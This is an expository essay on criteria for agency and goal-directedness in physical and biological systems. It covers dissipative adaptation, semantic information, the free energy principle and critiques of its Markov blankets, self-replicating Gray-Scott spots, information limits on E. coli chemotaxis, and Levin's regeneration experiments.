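The amount of information a system uses is no better a guide. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) prove in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* that a controller needs information to succeed at a simple regulation task, but they also construct controllers with identical information measures, some of which succeed while others fail. A thermostat that heats a room only when the room is already hot responds to the temperature just as much as one that works.

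### Dissipative adaptation

The physicist Jeremy England proposed that matter can come to look adapted to its surroundings simply by absorbing and releasing energy. When a changing outside force drives a collection of particles, some of them occasionally absorb enough energy to move into a new arrangement, then lose that energy as heat. Without the energy they can't easily move back, so the changes accumulate. England called this dissipative adaptation. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), a paper from his group, notes that, unlike natural selection, this mechanism doesn't require anything to reproduce.

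The argument rests on a comparison between a process and the same process run backwards. If the two arrangements have equal energy and the change releases heat Q, the forward process is more likely than its reverse by a factor of

exp(Q / k_B T).

A change that releases 10 k_B T of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. But *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) points out that this doesn't make it more likely than a different change from the same starting point. If one rearrangement releases 10 k_B T and another releases 5, both are hard to undo, but the heat released doesn't alone determine which will happen. In Kachman, Owen and England's simulation of a toy chemistry, absorbing energy drove the system into arrangements that were worse at absorbing it.

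Even where the mechanism works, a system can absorb and dissipate energy without pursuing a goal. A hurricane dissipates an enormous amount of energy, but the surrounding winds carry it along, even over land, where it dies out. *The world beyond physics* (2022) credits the biologist Stuart Kauffman with another distinction. Organisms use energy to build their own boundaries, such as a cell's membrane, while structures like hurricanes depend on boundaries that their surroundings impose.

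### Information that a system needs in order to persist

Kolchinsky and Wolpert tried to define which information matters to a system without first assigning it a goal. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to keep existing. To measure it, an experimenter scrambles the correlations between the system and its environment and measures how much this reduces the system's ability to persist. Their worked example is a simulated food-seeker, which could be a cell in a narrow channel.

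1. Decide what counts as the cell and what counts as its environment, and choose a period to study. Food is equally likely to be at any of five positions in a row. The cell starts in the middle with an accurate record of where the food is, which amounts to log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits.
2. Choose a measure of how well the cell persists, called a viability function. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the entropy of the cell's state with a minus sign in front. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a cell's atoms make a living cell, so a cell that dies can end up in vastly more states.
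3. Take many such cells and shuffle their records, so that no cell's record has anything to do with where its own food is.
4. Compare the cells with and without shuffling. A cell moves toward the recorded position and eats if it comes within one position of the food. With accurate records, every cell eats. With shuffled records, the cells still eat whenever the food is in one of the three middle positions, but only two times in five when it is at an end, so 24% of them starve.
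5. Look for the most scrambling that does no harm. Cells lose nothing if their records no longer distinguish between the three middle positions. They need to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in between, which takes 1.37 bits.

The cell therefore has 1.37 bits of semantic information, and the other 0.95 bits make no difference to its survival. The method can also detect harmful information. If a mutant cell senses food and swims away from it, scrambling its records improves its chances of survival.

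Scrambling affects other systems very differently. Rocks moved to other fields would crumble no faster over the following year. Hurricanes moved to other patches of warm ocean would be about as strong an hour later. But birds that have hidden food for the winter would be more likely to starve if moved to an unfamiliar forest. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information. By this criterion, the birds are agents but the rocks and hurricanes are not, and applying it doesn't require ascribing beliefs or desires to any of them.

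Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the method to a simulated forager that burns energy as it moves and dies when it runs out. They added errors to its sense of direction, running 10,000 simulations at each of 200 levels of error. Small errors barely affected how long it lived, but beyond a threshold its lifetime fell sharply. The threshold depends on the ratio of the forager's reach to its sensing range. If it senses food twice as far away as it can reach, errors of up to 30 degrees either way are nearly harmless, because it still passes close enough to collect the food. It then needs about 2.6 bits of information about the food's direction each time it detects food. The threshold was the same for four different ways of searching, which suggests that the method can give stable results, at least in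 a model this simple.

The criterion still depends on the observer because, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge, the scientist chooses the viability function, the period and the boundary between system and environment. They propose choosing the boundary and period that give the most semantic information, which might allow an automatic search for agents, but they left this for later work. Choosing them this way would partly answer Abel and colleagues' objection that agency depends on the observer's frame, which *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) had also raised.

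Low entropy is also an imperfect measure of survival, since a frozen cell has low entropy too. Some things that are plainly not agents might also pass the test. For example, the last patches of snow in spring lie in shady hollows, and many would melt sooner if someone moved them to random places. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's second measure counts only information a system gains over time, so it would probably exclude the snow.

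A deeper problem is that the criterion avoids choosing a goal for each system by assuming that they all have the same one, which is to persist. This suits a bacterium fairly well, but a Pacific salmon swims upriver to spawn and then dies, and a honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies too. A chess program keeps running whether it wins or loses, so by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure it has no semantic information about the position on the board. *Causal Leverage Density* (Bartlett, 2024) offers a version of semantic information that doesn't center on survival. Djordjevic accepts that physics alone can't determine what counts as success, so for artificial systems the standard may have to come from outside.

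## The free energy principle and attempts to test it

The neuroscientist Karl Friston also starts from the fact that some things persist, but he tries to deduce that they will behave as if they had beliefs about their surroundings. His free energy principle began as a theory of the brain, and he later extended it to anything that keeps a recognisable form. If he is right, physics explains why organisms look like agents, but it becomes harder to explain why stones, which also keep their form, do not.

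### From persistence to inference

*Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) gave the argument in a form meant to cover all living things, and *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) restated it more carefully. For a bacterium, the argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Something that persists keeps returning to a limited range of states. The bacterium's chemistry fluctuates, but it stays within the range that keeps the cell alive.
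2. The forces between its parts act over short distances, so the inside and the outside affect each other only through a boundary. The boundary has sensory states, such as those of the receptors, which respond to the outside. It also has active states, such as the motion of the flagella that drive the cell, which respond to the inside.
3. This boundary is a Markov blanket, which means that the inside and the outside are statistically independent for anyone who knows the boundary's state.
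4. For each state of the blanket, there is a most likely state of the inside and a probability distribution over states of the outside. An observer can pair the two and treat the inside as encoding a belief about the outside.
5. The inside and the active states will then appear to change in ways that reduce variational free energy, a measure of how badly the belief fits what the senses register.

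Friston previously argued that organisms must minimise free energy because they would otherwise fall apart. He came to see this as somewhat tautological and reversed it, arguing that anything that exists will *appear* to minimise free energy. The claim is about how we can describe a system, and it doesn't require the system to calculate anything.

If μ is the state of the inside, η the state of the outside and b the state of the blanket, the blanket condition is

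p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) × p(η | b).

This is the mediation condition for natural latents, with the blanket as the latent variable.

For an example of free energy, suppose that sugar near the bacterium is equally likely to be plentiful or scarce. Its receptors are active with probability 0.8 when sugar is plentiful and 0.2 when it is scarce. If the receptors are active, the exact probability that sugar is plentiful is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. For a belief q about the cause s of an observation o, the free energy is

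F = −ln p(o) + Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s|o)].

The first term is the surprise, which is large for improbable observations. The second measures how far the belief is from the exact answer and is zero only when they match. Active receptors have an overall probability of 0.5, so the surprise is 0.693 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A belief of 0.8 matches the exact answer, so its free energy is also 0.693. If the belief stays at its earlier value of 0.5, the free energy is 0.916. It is also 0.916 if the belief moves to complete certainty that sugar is plentiful, so free energy rises when a belief goes further than the evidence supports as well as when it ignores the evidence.

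The formula seems to require the exact answer in advance, but it can be rearranged as

F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s)] − Σ q(s) ln p(o|s),

which uses only the prior probability of each cause and the probability of the observation under each cause. For the unrevised belief, the first sum is zero and the second gives −½(ln 0.8 + ln 0.2) = 0.916. This is why statisticians find free energy useful: they can reduce it step by step even when the exact answer is too hard to calculate.

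Revising a belief can lower free energy only as far as the surprise, but action can lower the surprise itself by changing what the senses register. Suppose that in the model attributed to the bacterium, sugar is plentiful 90% of the time. Active receptors then have probability 0.74 and a surprise of 0.30 nats, while inactive ones have a surprise of 1.35 nats. The cell lowers its average surprise by swimming toward sugar, which keeps its receptors active more often.

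In this example, an expectation of plentiful sugar has the same effect as a desire for it. Under a model in which sugar is expected to be scarce, swimming away from it would be the better policy. The principle of minimising free energy therefore yields no predictions until someone specifies the model, and Friston's argument derives the model from the states that the system already tends to occupy. So the principle can redescribe where a system tends to end up, but only after someone has found that out.

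### The principle and active inference

Active inference is a theory of behaviour based on the same mathematics. A researcher writes down an agent's supposed beliefs and preferences and assumes that it chooses the actions with the lowest *expected* free energy, which is how undesirable an action's outcomes are expected to be minus the information the action is expected to provide. The researcher can then compare the predicted actions with what a person or animal does.

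Suppose food is equally likely to be in either of two burrows, and a fox can sniff the ground for a clue that is right 80% of the time. Sniffing reduces its uncertainty from 0.693 to 0.500 nats, so the expected information gain is 0.193 nats. A fox that cared only about food would sniff too, since this raises its chance of a meal from 50% to 80%. To distinguish active inference from the theory that the fox cares only about food, an experimenter could offer information about something unrelated to food. If the fox's model includes that thing, active inference predicts that the fox will make a small sacrifice to learn about it. But any theory in which animals are somewhat curious predicts this as well.

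*Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (Kearney, 2026) reports Friston's view that the free energy principle is a mathematical construct, for which falsifiability is not a clear goal. Kearney considers active inference falsifiable, though some critics think its predictions are too similar to those of other theories. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (Gardner and Baulin, 2025) notes that active inference is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning under certain assumptions.

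A successful prediction by active inference would therefore be evidence about how some animal behaves, not evidence that everything with a boundary makes inferences. The free energy principle has to be justified by its proof, and a mistake in that proof would not refute a model that simply assumes an agent that works by active inference.

### Gaps in the proof

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, checked Friston's 2013 derivation line by line. They found that papers on the principle used two definitions of a Markov blanket as if they were equivalent, although neither implies the other. The first requires that the inside and the outside have no direct effect on each other, and the second that they are statistically independent given the boundary.

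One of their counterexamples has four variables: an outside, a sensory variable, an active variable and an inside. Each tends to return to zero, random noise disturbs all of them, and the outside and the inside affect each other only through the two boundary variables. This system has a blanket by the first definition. But the inside and the outside still have a correlation of about 0.15 when both boundary variables are known, so the system has no blanket by the second definition.

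Biehl and colleagues then found that the derivation fails even for systems that satisfy both definitions. In some of them, no belief encoded by the inside makes the free energy equations true. In others there is such a belief, but it can be arbitrarily far from the correct one. Friston had inferred that the two must match because the gap between them doesn't change as the internal and active states change, but a constant gap need not be zero.

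Later versions of the principle avoid these counterexamples by attributing the belief to the *most likely* internal state for a given boundary state. Biehl and colleagues treat this as a different theory that their proofs don't refute. But they point out that the most likely internal state is calculated from the boundary, so it can't contain any information about the outside that the boundary lacks. This makes it unclear why we should attribute the belief to the inside rather than to the boundary.

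In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues examined how often the required conditions hold in weakly coupled linear systems, where each variable responds slightly and proportionally to the others. These are about the simplest systems to which the argument could apply, and most of them have no exact Markov blanket.

The failure can be very small. For one variable of each kind, with equal noise, the leftover correlation between the inside and the outside is approximately

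¼ × (c₁c₂ + c₃c₄),

where c₁ and c₂ are the strengths with which the sensory variable affects the outside and the inside, and c₃ and c₄ are the same for the active variable. If all four are 0.1, the correlation is only 0.005, which most people would accept as a blanket for practical purposes. But in such a system the inside also responds very little to what the senses register. In Biehl and colleagues' counterexample the strengths are all two thirds, and the leftover correlation is 30 times as large.

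The derivation also requires the boundary to block certain circulating flows, which is a more restrictive condition. In these systems, that happens only if each part affects its neighbour exactly as strongly as the neighbour affects it. Living things lack this symmetry. For example, a bacterium's receptors respond to sugar far more than the sugar responds to the receptors.

The third problem is that the argument shows, at best, only how systems change on average. Over all the moments when the boundary is in a given state, the average change is toward lower free energy. We may learn little from this about what any one system does. When a child's swing passes a point slightly to the left of centre, it is moving left half the time and right half the time, so its average velocity there is zero, yet it never stands still at that point. When Aguilera and colleagues simulated linear systems, the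 path predicted from average changes soon drifted away from the actual one, even with very little noise.

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object to how blankets are interpreted, whether or not the proofs can be repaired. Baltieri (2021), a co-author, explains in a post of the same name that Markov blankets began as a technical tool for statistical inference, and Friston's followers came to treat them as real boundaries between agents and their environments. For example, once both parents' genes are known, the grandparents' genes provide no more information about a child's, so the parents statistically screen the child from the grandparents without being a physical boundary around the child.

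Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) accept the warning in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, but prefer a continuum between blankets as tools and blankets as real features of the world. That seems reasonable for a cell, whose membrane is a physical barrier and might also be a statistical one. Researchers still have to show, in each case, that the physical and statistical boundaries coincide.

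### Blankets with a history, and blankets that move

In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, Heins and Da Costa (2022), who defend the principle, concede the main technical point, that the absence of direct contact between inside and outside doesn't guarantee a blanket. They derive the extra conditions that would. They also suggest that blankets may be common in large systems whose parts interact only with their neighbours. Most pairs of parts in such systems don't interact directly, so most of the terms that would prevent a blanket are zero. Whether this holds in practice depends on how real systems are connected, which they leave to future work.

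Other defenders changed the definition. The original condition concerns a single instant, and memory is enough to violate it. Suppose the sugar level stays the same for two moments, the receptors register it correctly 80% of the time at each moment, and the cell keeps a record of the first reading. If the receptors are active now, sugar is plentiful with probability 0.8. Given the cell's record as well, that probability rises to 0.94 if the first reading was also active and falls to 0.5 if it was not. The inside therefore carries information about the outside that the boundary's present state lacks, so the boundary is not a blanket. Competent agents with limited senses need memory, so the original condition tends to exclude the systems it was meant to describe.

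An observer who knew both readings would learn nothing more from the cell's record. In general, the inside and the outside are independent given the boundary's complete history if they never affect each other directly, each part of the boundary responds directly to only one of them, and their random disturbances are independent. Da Costa (2023) concluded in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* that blankets should be defined over histories. A blanket over histories may often imply one that holds at each instant, but this conjecture has only partial proofs.

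The change solves the existence problem but makes blankets much less informative. If every system without direct contact between inside and outside has one, finding a blanket shows only that the inside and outside are not in direct contact.

Another objection was that living things replace their material, so no fixed set of atoms can be a cell's boundary. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, answer this with an algorithm that finds moving boundaries. It takes data on the behaviour of many small elements over time and labels each one as inside an object, on its boundary or part of the environment. The labels can change from moment to moment. The algorithm favours labellings that give the whole system simple laws of motion.

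In a burning fuse, for example, each piece of fuse is ahead of the flame, then briefly in it, then behind it, so the pattern of labels travels steadily along the fuse. Beck and Ramstead report that the algorithm correctly labelled the parts of a burning fuse, a simulated cell, the Lorenz attractor (a standard example of chaos) and Newton's cradle (a desk toy with a row of swinging steel balls).

The method also classifies two objects as the same type if their boundaries behave in the same way over time, whatever is inside them. When the boundary divides into sensing and acting parts, its statistics include the object's policy, which is the probability of each action given what the object has sensed so far. A researcher could use such a method to locate a possible agent and describe its behaviour without choosing the boundary by hand. This partly answers the complaint that agency depends on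 where an observer draws the line. But the algorithm finds objects of every kind, not only agents. Beck and Ramstead themselves say that a blanket indicates only that the system can be divided into two interacting parts.

### A test on self-replicating spots

Few researchers had checked whether anything resembling an organism has a Markov blanket. In October 2026, Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, did so for spots in a simulated chemical reaction. The Gray–Scott model has two chemicals, a food U and an activator V. One molecule of U and two of V react to give three of V, so the activator makes more of itself by consuming food. If u and v are the two concentrations, they change according to

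∂u/∂t = D_u ∇²u − uv² + f(1 − u)

∂v/∂t = D_v ∇²v + uv² − (f + k)v.

In each equation, the first term describes how the chemical spreads and the second describes the reaction. The last terms supply fresh food at rate f and remove the activator at rate f + k. Pearson showed in 1993 that this model can produce spots of activator that grow, stretch and divide in two. When crowded, the spots compete for food, and some die. The spots seem good candidates for having blankets, since each is compact, lasts for a while and exchanges material with its surroundings.

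Pearson measured the average activator concentration in each spot's core and in a ring just outside it. He used the net flow of each chemical across the spot's edge as the candidate blanket. If this flow were a blanket, the core and the ring would share no information once the flow was known. The sample was 96,315 observations of spots from 500 snapshots of one long simulation.

| What the observer knows | Information shared by core and ring (nats) |
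|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Flow of both chemicals across the edge | 0.130 |
| Concentrations of both chemicals at the edge | 0.061 |

Knowing the flow made the core and the ring *more* dependent, by about 73%. Pearson's explanation is that the flow depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides. If we know that the inside is 3 units more concentrated than the outside, then learning that the inside is at 10 tells us that the outside is at 7, even if the two were unrelated before. Knowing the concentrations at the edge doesn't cause this problem, but it removed only a fifth of the dependence.

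A thick boundary worked much better. When Pearson conditioned on the flow and a band of the surrounding chemicals 24 pixels wide, slightly more than a spot's radius, the core was almost independent of everything beyond the band. He repeated the measurement on disks of the same size in areas without spots. These also had blankets, and a 16-pixel band was enough. So the thick blanket results from chemicals spreading only gradually, and having one doesn't distinguish a spot from background.

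Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots, treating each spot's core as if it encoded a belief about its surroundings. The free energy rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards, as one might hope for something lifelike. But a crude measure of how far the spot's profile was from the average followed almost the same curve, with a correlation of 0.93. The model's equations contain no beliefs, and Pearson could calculate the free energy whether or not the spots were inferring anything, so this rise and fall is not evidence of inference.

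This is a careful test of a narrow claim. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, justifies using averages for the core and the ring, because if those averages are dependent given some blanket, the full inside and outside must be too. But the theorem doesn't justify Pearson's choice of blanket, which summarised the whole edge of a spot in two numbers. The concentrations at every point along the edge might have screened the inside better. Friston's derivation also assumes random noise, which the simulation lacks, and the simulation covers only one setting of one model. Finally, Pearson tested the boundary at single instants, so the result counts against the 2013 claim that short-range forces readily produce blankets but doesn't test the later version, which concerns complete histories.

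### Stones, flames and thermostats

In 2013, Friston thought that a cell's surface could be a Markov blanket but that a candle flame could not have one, because the flow of gas destroys any pattern among its molecules almost at once. Beck and Ramstead allow blankets to move, so a flame can have one. Neither account excludes stones. The sun warms a stone through its surface, so the stone's internal temperature is related to the weather, but someone who knew the surface's complete history would learn nothing more about the temperature from the weather, or about the weather from the temperature. The stone therefore has beliefs about the weather by the same reasoning that is used to attribute beliefs about sugar to a bacterium.

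Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, argue that every living system has a Markov blanket, and that blankets can form inside larger blankets, from single cells up to whole people. Even if this is true, it doesn't help us identify agents, because many nonliving things also have Markov blankets. It also doesn't show which of the nested systems is the agent.

Friston and colleagues accept that the principle covers far more than agents, and they sort what it covers into kinds. Inert things, presumably including stones, have no active states. Some active things are "strange", meaning that their actions affect their insides only through what they sense. The inside of a strange thing has no direct access to the thing's actions, so it must infer them along with the rest of the world. Friston and colleagues suggest that strange things may be the ones to call agents.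 A bacterium might qualify, since its swimming affects its internal signals largely by changing how much sugar its receptors detect.

This separates a bacterium from a stone, but so would checking whether each can sense and act. The distinction depends on how a thing's parts are connected, which an investigator can find out without calculating any free energy. It also groups thermostats with bacteria, because a heater affects the thermostat's switch only by warming the air around the sensor. That may be acceptable, since the intentional stance works a little on thermostats too. But a system can be strange in this sense without being goal-directed.

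## Experiments on bacteria, embryos and regenerating animals

Biologists can measure how well a bacterium reaches food without first deciding what kind of thing it is. They can also test how goal-directed an organism is by putting obstacles in its way. The best-measured case is *E. coli*, because researchers can record both how fast it moves toward an attractive chemical and what its signalling proteins are doing.

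### How fast a bacterium could climb

*E. coli* climbs a gradient by tumbling less often when conditions are improving. A typical cell swims at about 23 micrometres per second and spends nearly 90% of its time running. Even during a run, collisions with water molecules gradually push it off course.

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, asked how fast an *E. coli* cell could climb an attractant gradient, given how much information it gets. They filmed cells in a one-millimetre channel between two reservoirs, one with more attractant than the other. For each gradient, they recorded over 100,000 seconds of swimming and averaged the cells' velocity toward the higher concentration. When the concentration rose by about 22% per millimetre, the cells climbed at about 0.86 micrometres per second, or 3.8% of their swimming speed.

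Information is harder to measure because a swimming cell's movements change the signal it senses. When a cell swimming toward a higher concentration turns around, the concentration it senses starts to fall. So even if a cell ignored its receptors, its movements would still have mutual information with their readings. Mattingly and colleagues needed only the information that flows from the signal to the behaviour, so they studied the signalling proteins in cells stuck to glass, whose behaviour couldn't change what they sensed. They combined three measurements.

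- They used the tracks of freely swimming cells to work out how quickly the concentration changes for a cell in a gradient.
- They raised and lowered the attractant around 442 stuck cells by 10%, ten times each way, and recorded how the enzymes attached to the receptors responded. Fluorescent proteins made this activity visible.
- They kept the attractant constant around 262 cells and recorded how much the same activity fluctuated anyway.

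In the gradient of 22% per millimetre, these measurements give an information rate of about 0.009 bits per second. At that rate, a cell would need almost two minutes to collect one bit, but it starts a new run about once a second. It therefore tumbles or keeps going with far less than the one bit it would need to be sure whether the concentration was rising.

Mattingly and colleagues proved that the climbing speed v can't exceed a limit set by the information rate I:

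v/v₀ ≤ F × √(I ln 2 / 12D).

Here v₀ is the swimming speed and D measures how quickly random collisions turn the cell. F is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how the cell tumbles, and is 0.53 for a typical cell. Because of the square root, a cell needs four times as much information to climb twice as fast.

At 0.009 bits per second, a cell can drift up the gradient at no more than about 5.7% of its swimming speed. The measured drift is 3.8%, two thirds of that maximum. Mattingly and colleagues put the overall figure at 66%, plus or minus 5 percentage points. So little information is enough because the errors average out over many runs, and a cell that is only slightly more likely to keep going when it is heading the right way will still drift up the gradient.

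No real cell could reach 100%, because the maximum requires an instant response and cells have to compare concentrations over time. The formula also treats the cell's tumbling behavior as fixed. In open liquid, a cell that tumbled less often than usual could climb the gradient faster with the same information. More frequent tumbles may be better in soft agar, where cells have to back out of dead ends.

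### Why the cell does not get more information

In 1977, the physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell pointed out that molecules reach a cell's receptors at random, so even a perfect sensor would make errors. At a concentration of one micromolar, about 120,000 molecules of the attractant aspartate reach the cell's cluster of receptors each second. A cell swimming straight up the gradient described above would receive about 480 more molecules each second than in the second before. But the difference between two such counts typically varies by about 490 by chance. By this rough calculation, a cell that counted perfectly could judge its direction correctly about five times in six by comparing two successive seconds.

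Berg and Purcell argued that real bacteria come close to this limit, and biophysicists believed it for nearly 50 years. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2025), Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues tested this claim by comparing the information in the molecules' arrivals with the information in the cell's signalling enzymes. In shallow gradients, the enzymes carried at most about 1.4% of the available information. In the steepest gradient the figure rose to about 10%, but mainly because a perfect counter's extra precision adds less information when the signal is strong. Even the best 5% of cells were probably far from the limit.

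Most of the information loss comes from noise inside the cell. Endres (2026) comments in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* that cells waste most of their sensory information. This is consistent with the 2021 result, because the loss occurs before or at the signalling enzymes, and the cell makes good use of the information that remains. Since climbing speed depends on the square root of information, a perfect sensor would in theory let the same cell climb a shallow gradient about eight times as fast.

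A cell doesn't need to be right about its direction on any particular run to climb a gradient. Berg and Purcell wrongly assumed that it must work out its direction reliably within a single run. They calculated how long a run this would take with a perfect sensor, found that real runs are only slightly longer, and concluded that the cell's sensing is nearly optimal. In simulations, however, cells climbed gradients in which the signal was far too weak to meet Berg and Purcell's condition.

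Whether *E. coli* is close to optimal depends on what we hold fixed. It uses the information in its enzymes well, but someone who assumed that evolution had perfected the sensor would overestimate that information by a factor of about 70. Applying theorems about optimal agents to organisms can therefore mislead, because evolution can leave a large gap between what an organism does and what physics allows, even in a single-celled organism performing a task that affects its survival.

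Mattingly and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. The sensor has to work across a wide range of concentrations and detect many chemicals, so only some of its receptors respond to any one of them. A better sensor might also take more energy than the improvement is worth. Or the cell may have other tasks, such as staying at a peak once it gets there. Migrating groups of bacteria create much steeper gradients than those in the experiment, and a crude sensor may be good enough for following these steeper gradients. Studying individual cells and mutants could help choose between these explanations, because if even one cell came close to the limit, the machinery couldn't be what limits the others.

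The experiments assumed that the cell's goal is to climb the gradient and scored it by climbing speed. If the cell has other tasks, some of what looks like poor performance results from naming the wrong goal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure of semantic information would instead count whatever information helps the cell survive. But researchers needed to assume a goal to identify the relevant information and derive a limit to compare the cell with.

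### Worms, tadpoles and frogs

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, studies how groups of cells build and repair bodies. He argues that cells and tissues pursue goals too, such as a particular body shape, and often cites experiments in which they cope with conditions their ancestors probably never faced.

Planarians are flatworms that can regrow their heads. In 2019, Maya Emmons-Bell and colleagues in Michael Levin's laboratory put planarians in water containing barium chloride. Barium blocks the channels through which cells release potassium, and the worms' heads soon disintegrated. But the worms stayed alive, and over the following weeks they grew new heads that could tolerate barium. The researchers compared gene activity in the new heads and ordinary heads, then used drugs to find out which differences mattered. Blocking calcium or chloride channels let ordinary heads survive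 barium, while blocking a family of channels called TRPM made the adapted heads vulnerable again.

*Mind Everywhere*, by Levin and the bioethicist David Resnik, describes barium as a completely novel problem, which the cells solved by finding a few useful genes in their whole genome. The interesting question is how they found them so quickly. But the problem may be less novel than it seems. The drug results suggest that barium does its damage by overexciting cells, and animals have had to cope with overexcited nerve cells for as long as they have had nerves. An inherited response to overexcitation would work against barium even if no planarian had ever encountered it.

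In the second experiment, in 2013, Douglas Blackiston and Levin removed the eyes of frog embryos and grafted embryonic eye tissue onto their tails. The grafts grew into normal-looking eyes. The tadpoles then received mild shocks in red light but not in blue. About a fifth of those whose new eye had sent nerve fibres to the spinal cord learned to avoid red light, whereas tadpoles with no eyes didn't. The fibres had no direct route to the brain, so the signals probably travelled up the spinal cord, but nobody knows how the brain learned to use them.

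This result is striking, but it shows only that some tadpoles could tell red light from blue, not that they saw shapes. It contrasts with an experiment from the 1940s in which Roger Sperry rotated the eyes of newts and frogs by 180 degrees. When their sight returned, the animals lunged down at food that was above them and never learned to correct the mistake. Someone who expected nervous systems to adapt to any disruption would have predicted the tadpoles' success but not the frogs' failure.

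Adult frogs can't normally regrow a leg, and the stump produces at most a spike of cartilage. In 2022, Nirosha Murugan and colleagues amputated a hind leg from adult African clawed frogs and covered the stump for 24 hours with a silicone cap containing a gel and five drugs. They chose the drugs for known effects, such as limiting inflammation and scarring and encouraging nerves to grow. Soon after the treatment, molecular pathways that embryos use to build their bodies became active. Over the next 18 months, many of the treated frogs grew a leg-like structure with bone, nerves and blood vessels. It ended in boneless, toe-like projections, and the frogs used it to swim.

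These experiments differ in how well they support goal-directedness. The frog experiment shows that a brief treatment can start a long and orderly process, but so can pressing a button on a dishwasher. To show that the leg tissue is aiming at a particular shape, researchers would have to disturb the leg as it grows and see whether it compensates. The planarians did overcome a disturbance, and so did some newts that Levin and Resnik mention. Newts with extra sets of chromosomes have larger cells, but their bodies stay the normal size. A kidney tubule usually has several cells around its wall, but when the cells are very large, a single cell can bend round to form the tube. The cells reach the same outcome by a different method, which is very close to William James's definition of intelligence.

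### When to say that cells have goals

Levin and Resnik think philosophical argument alone can't settle whether cells have goals. In the second part of *Mind Everywhere* (February 2026), they count a system as having a goal whenever tools designed for goal-directed systems let us predict and control it well. A thermostat meets this criterion, but a lump of granite doesn't. The tools include control theory, which engineers use to design thermostats, and the methods animal psychologists use for training.

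Levin and Resnik's approach resembles Dennett's intentional stance, but Dennett was mainly concerned with prediction, while they care at least as much about control. They arrange systems by what it takes to change their behaviour. A clock needs someone to adjust its parts, a dog can learn from rewards, and a person may respond to an argument. Levin's earlier *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* gave three hallmarks of a self: the ability to pursue goals, having compound memories, and being something that others can reward.

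One sign that a description is at the right level is that a little effort produces a large result. If researchers had to direct every cell in a regrowing leg, they would need an impossible amount of information. If a day's treatment is enough, the cells are evidently directing most of the regrowth themselves. Levin and Resnik conclude that it is more useful to think of the cells as solving a problem than as following instructions. But the dishwasher example shows that a small trigger with a large effect isn't sufficient evidence. The criterion would be more convincing if it also required the system to compensate when something goes wrong.

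Planarians illustrate the criterion better. If a body stores a target shape, researchers might change the target without changing the machinery, much as people turn a thermostat's dial without rewiring the heater. Levin's group has done something like this by briefly blocking the channels that let neighbouring cells share electrical signals. A fragment cut from a treated worm can grow a head at each end. If researchers later cut the two-headed worm in plain water, the pieces grow two heads again, although their DNA sequence is unchanged. The idea of a stored target predicts this persistence and also suggested an intervention.

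Levin has applied the same approach to a computer program that sorts numbers. With Taining Zhang and Adam Goldstein, he simulated a row of numbers in which each number follows its own simple rule for swapping places with others, with no central program in charge. The row could still sort itself fairly well when some numbers were stuck, and it sometimes became less sorted before improving. When numbers followed different rules, those with the same rule tended to cluster together partway through, although the code contained no instruction to do this. These results are surprising, but the code is short and completely known, so it explains them fully. The temporary clustering could arise because numbers with the same rule move at similar speeds, in which case calling it a goal would add nothing to the explanation.

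The criterion also requires prediction and control to be *better* than some alternative allows. Levin and Resnik accept that a physical mechanism underlies everything they describe, and they think simple regulation, such as keeping a temperature steady, may not need to be described in terms of agency. A fair comparison would give one team a goal-based model and another a mechanistic model, with the same data and budget, and see which team better predicts the results of new interventions. None of the three experiments with worms, tadpoles and frogs made that comparison.

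### Does agency explain anything?

In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue that agency is a concept without a research programme. They agree that organisms behave as if they had goals, but think biologists should explain this behaviour rather than use it as an explanation. For example, clotting, inflammation and cell division explain how a wound heals, and natural selection explains why animals have those mechanisms. Someone could add that the wound heals because the animal is an agent, but no experiment can remove the agency and leave everything else in place. The claim also doesn't help anyone predict when healing will fail or produce a tumour.

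DiFrisco and Gawne also object that behaviour alone doesn't reveal a system's goal. For example, all animals reach death from many starting points and despite disturbance, but nobody thinks death is their goal. Males of *Antechinus*, a group of small Australian marsupials, mate so frantically that they die soon after the breeding season. To find out whether this behaviour is adaptive, a biologist has to count offspring, which means appealing to natural selection.

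A tendency to compensate for disturbance distinguishes many goals from mere endpoints. A bacterium turned away from an attractant finds its way back, but a dog cured of an infection doesn't seek death by other means. Related goals are harder to tell apart, though experiments can sometimes do it. In the 2021 chemotaxis experiment, *E. coli* swam toward higher concentrations of a form of aspartate that they can't digest. Their swimming therefore tends to bring them to high concentrations of certain chemicals, not to nutrition itself. Selection explains why those chemicals usually accompany food.

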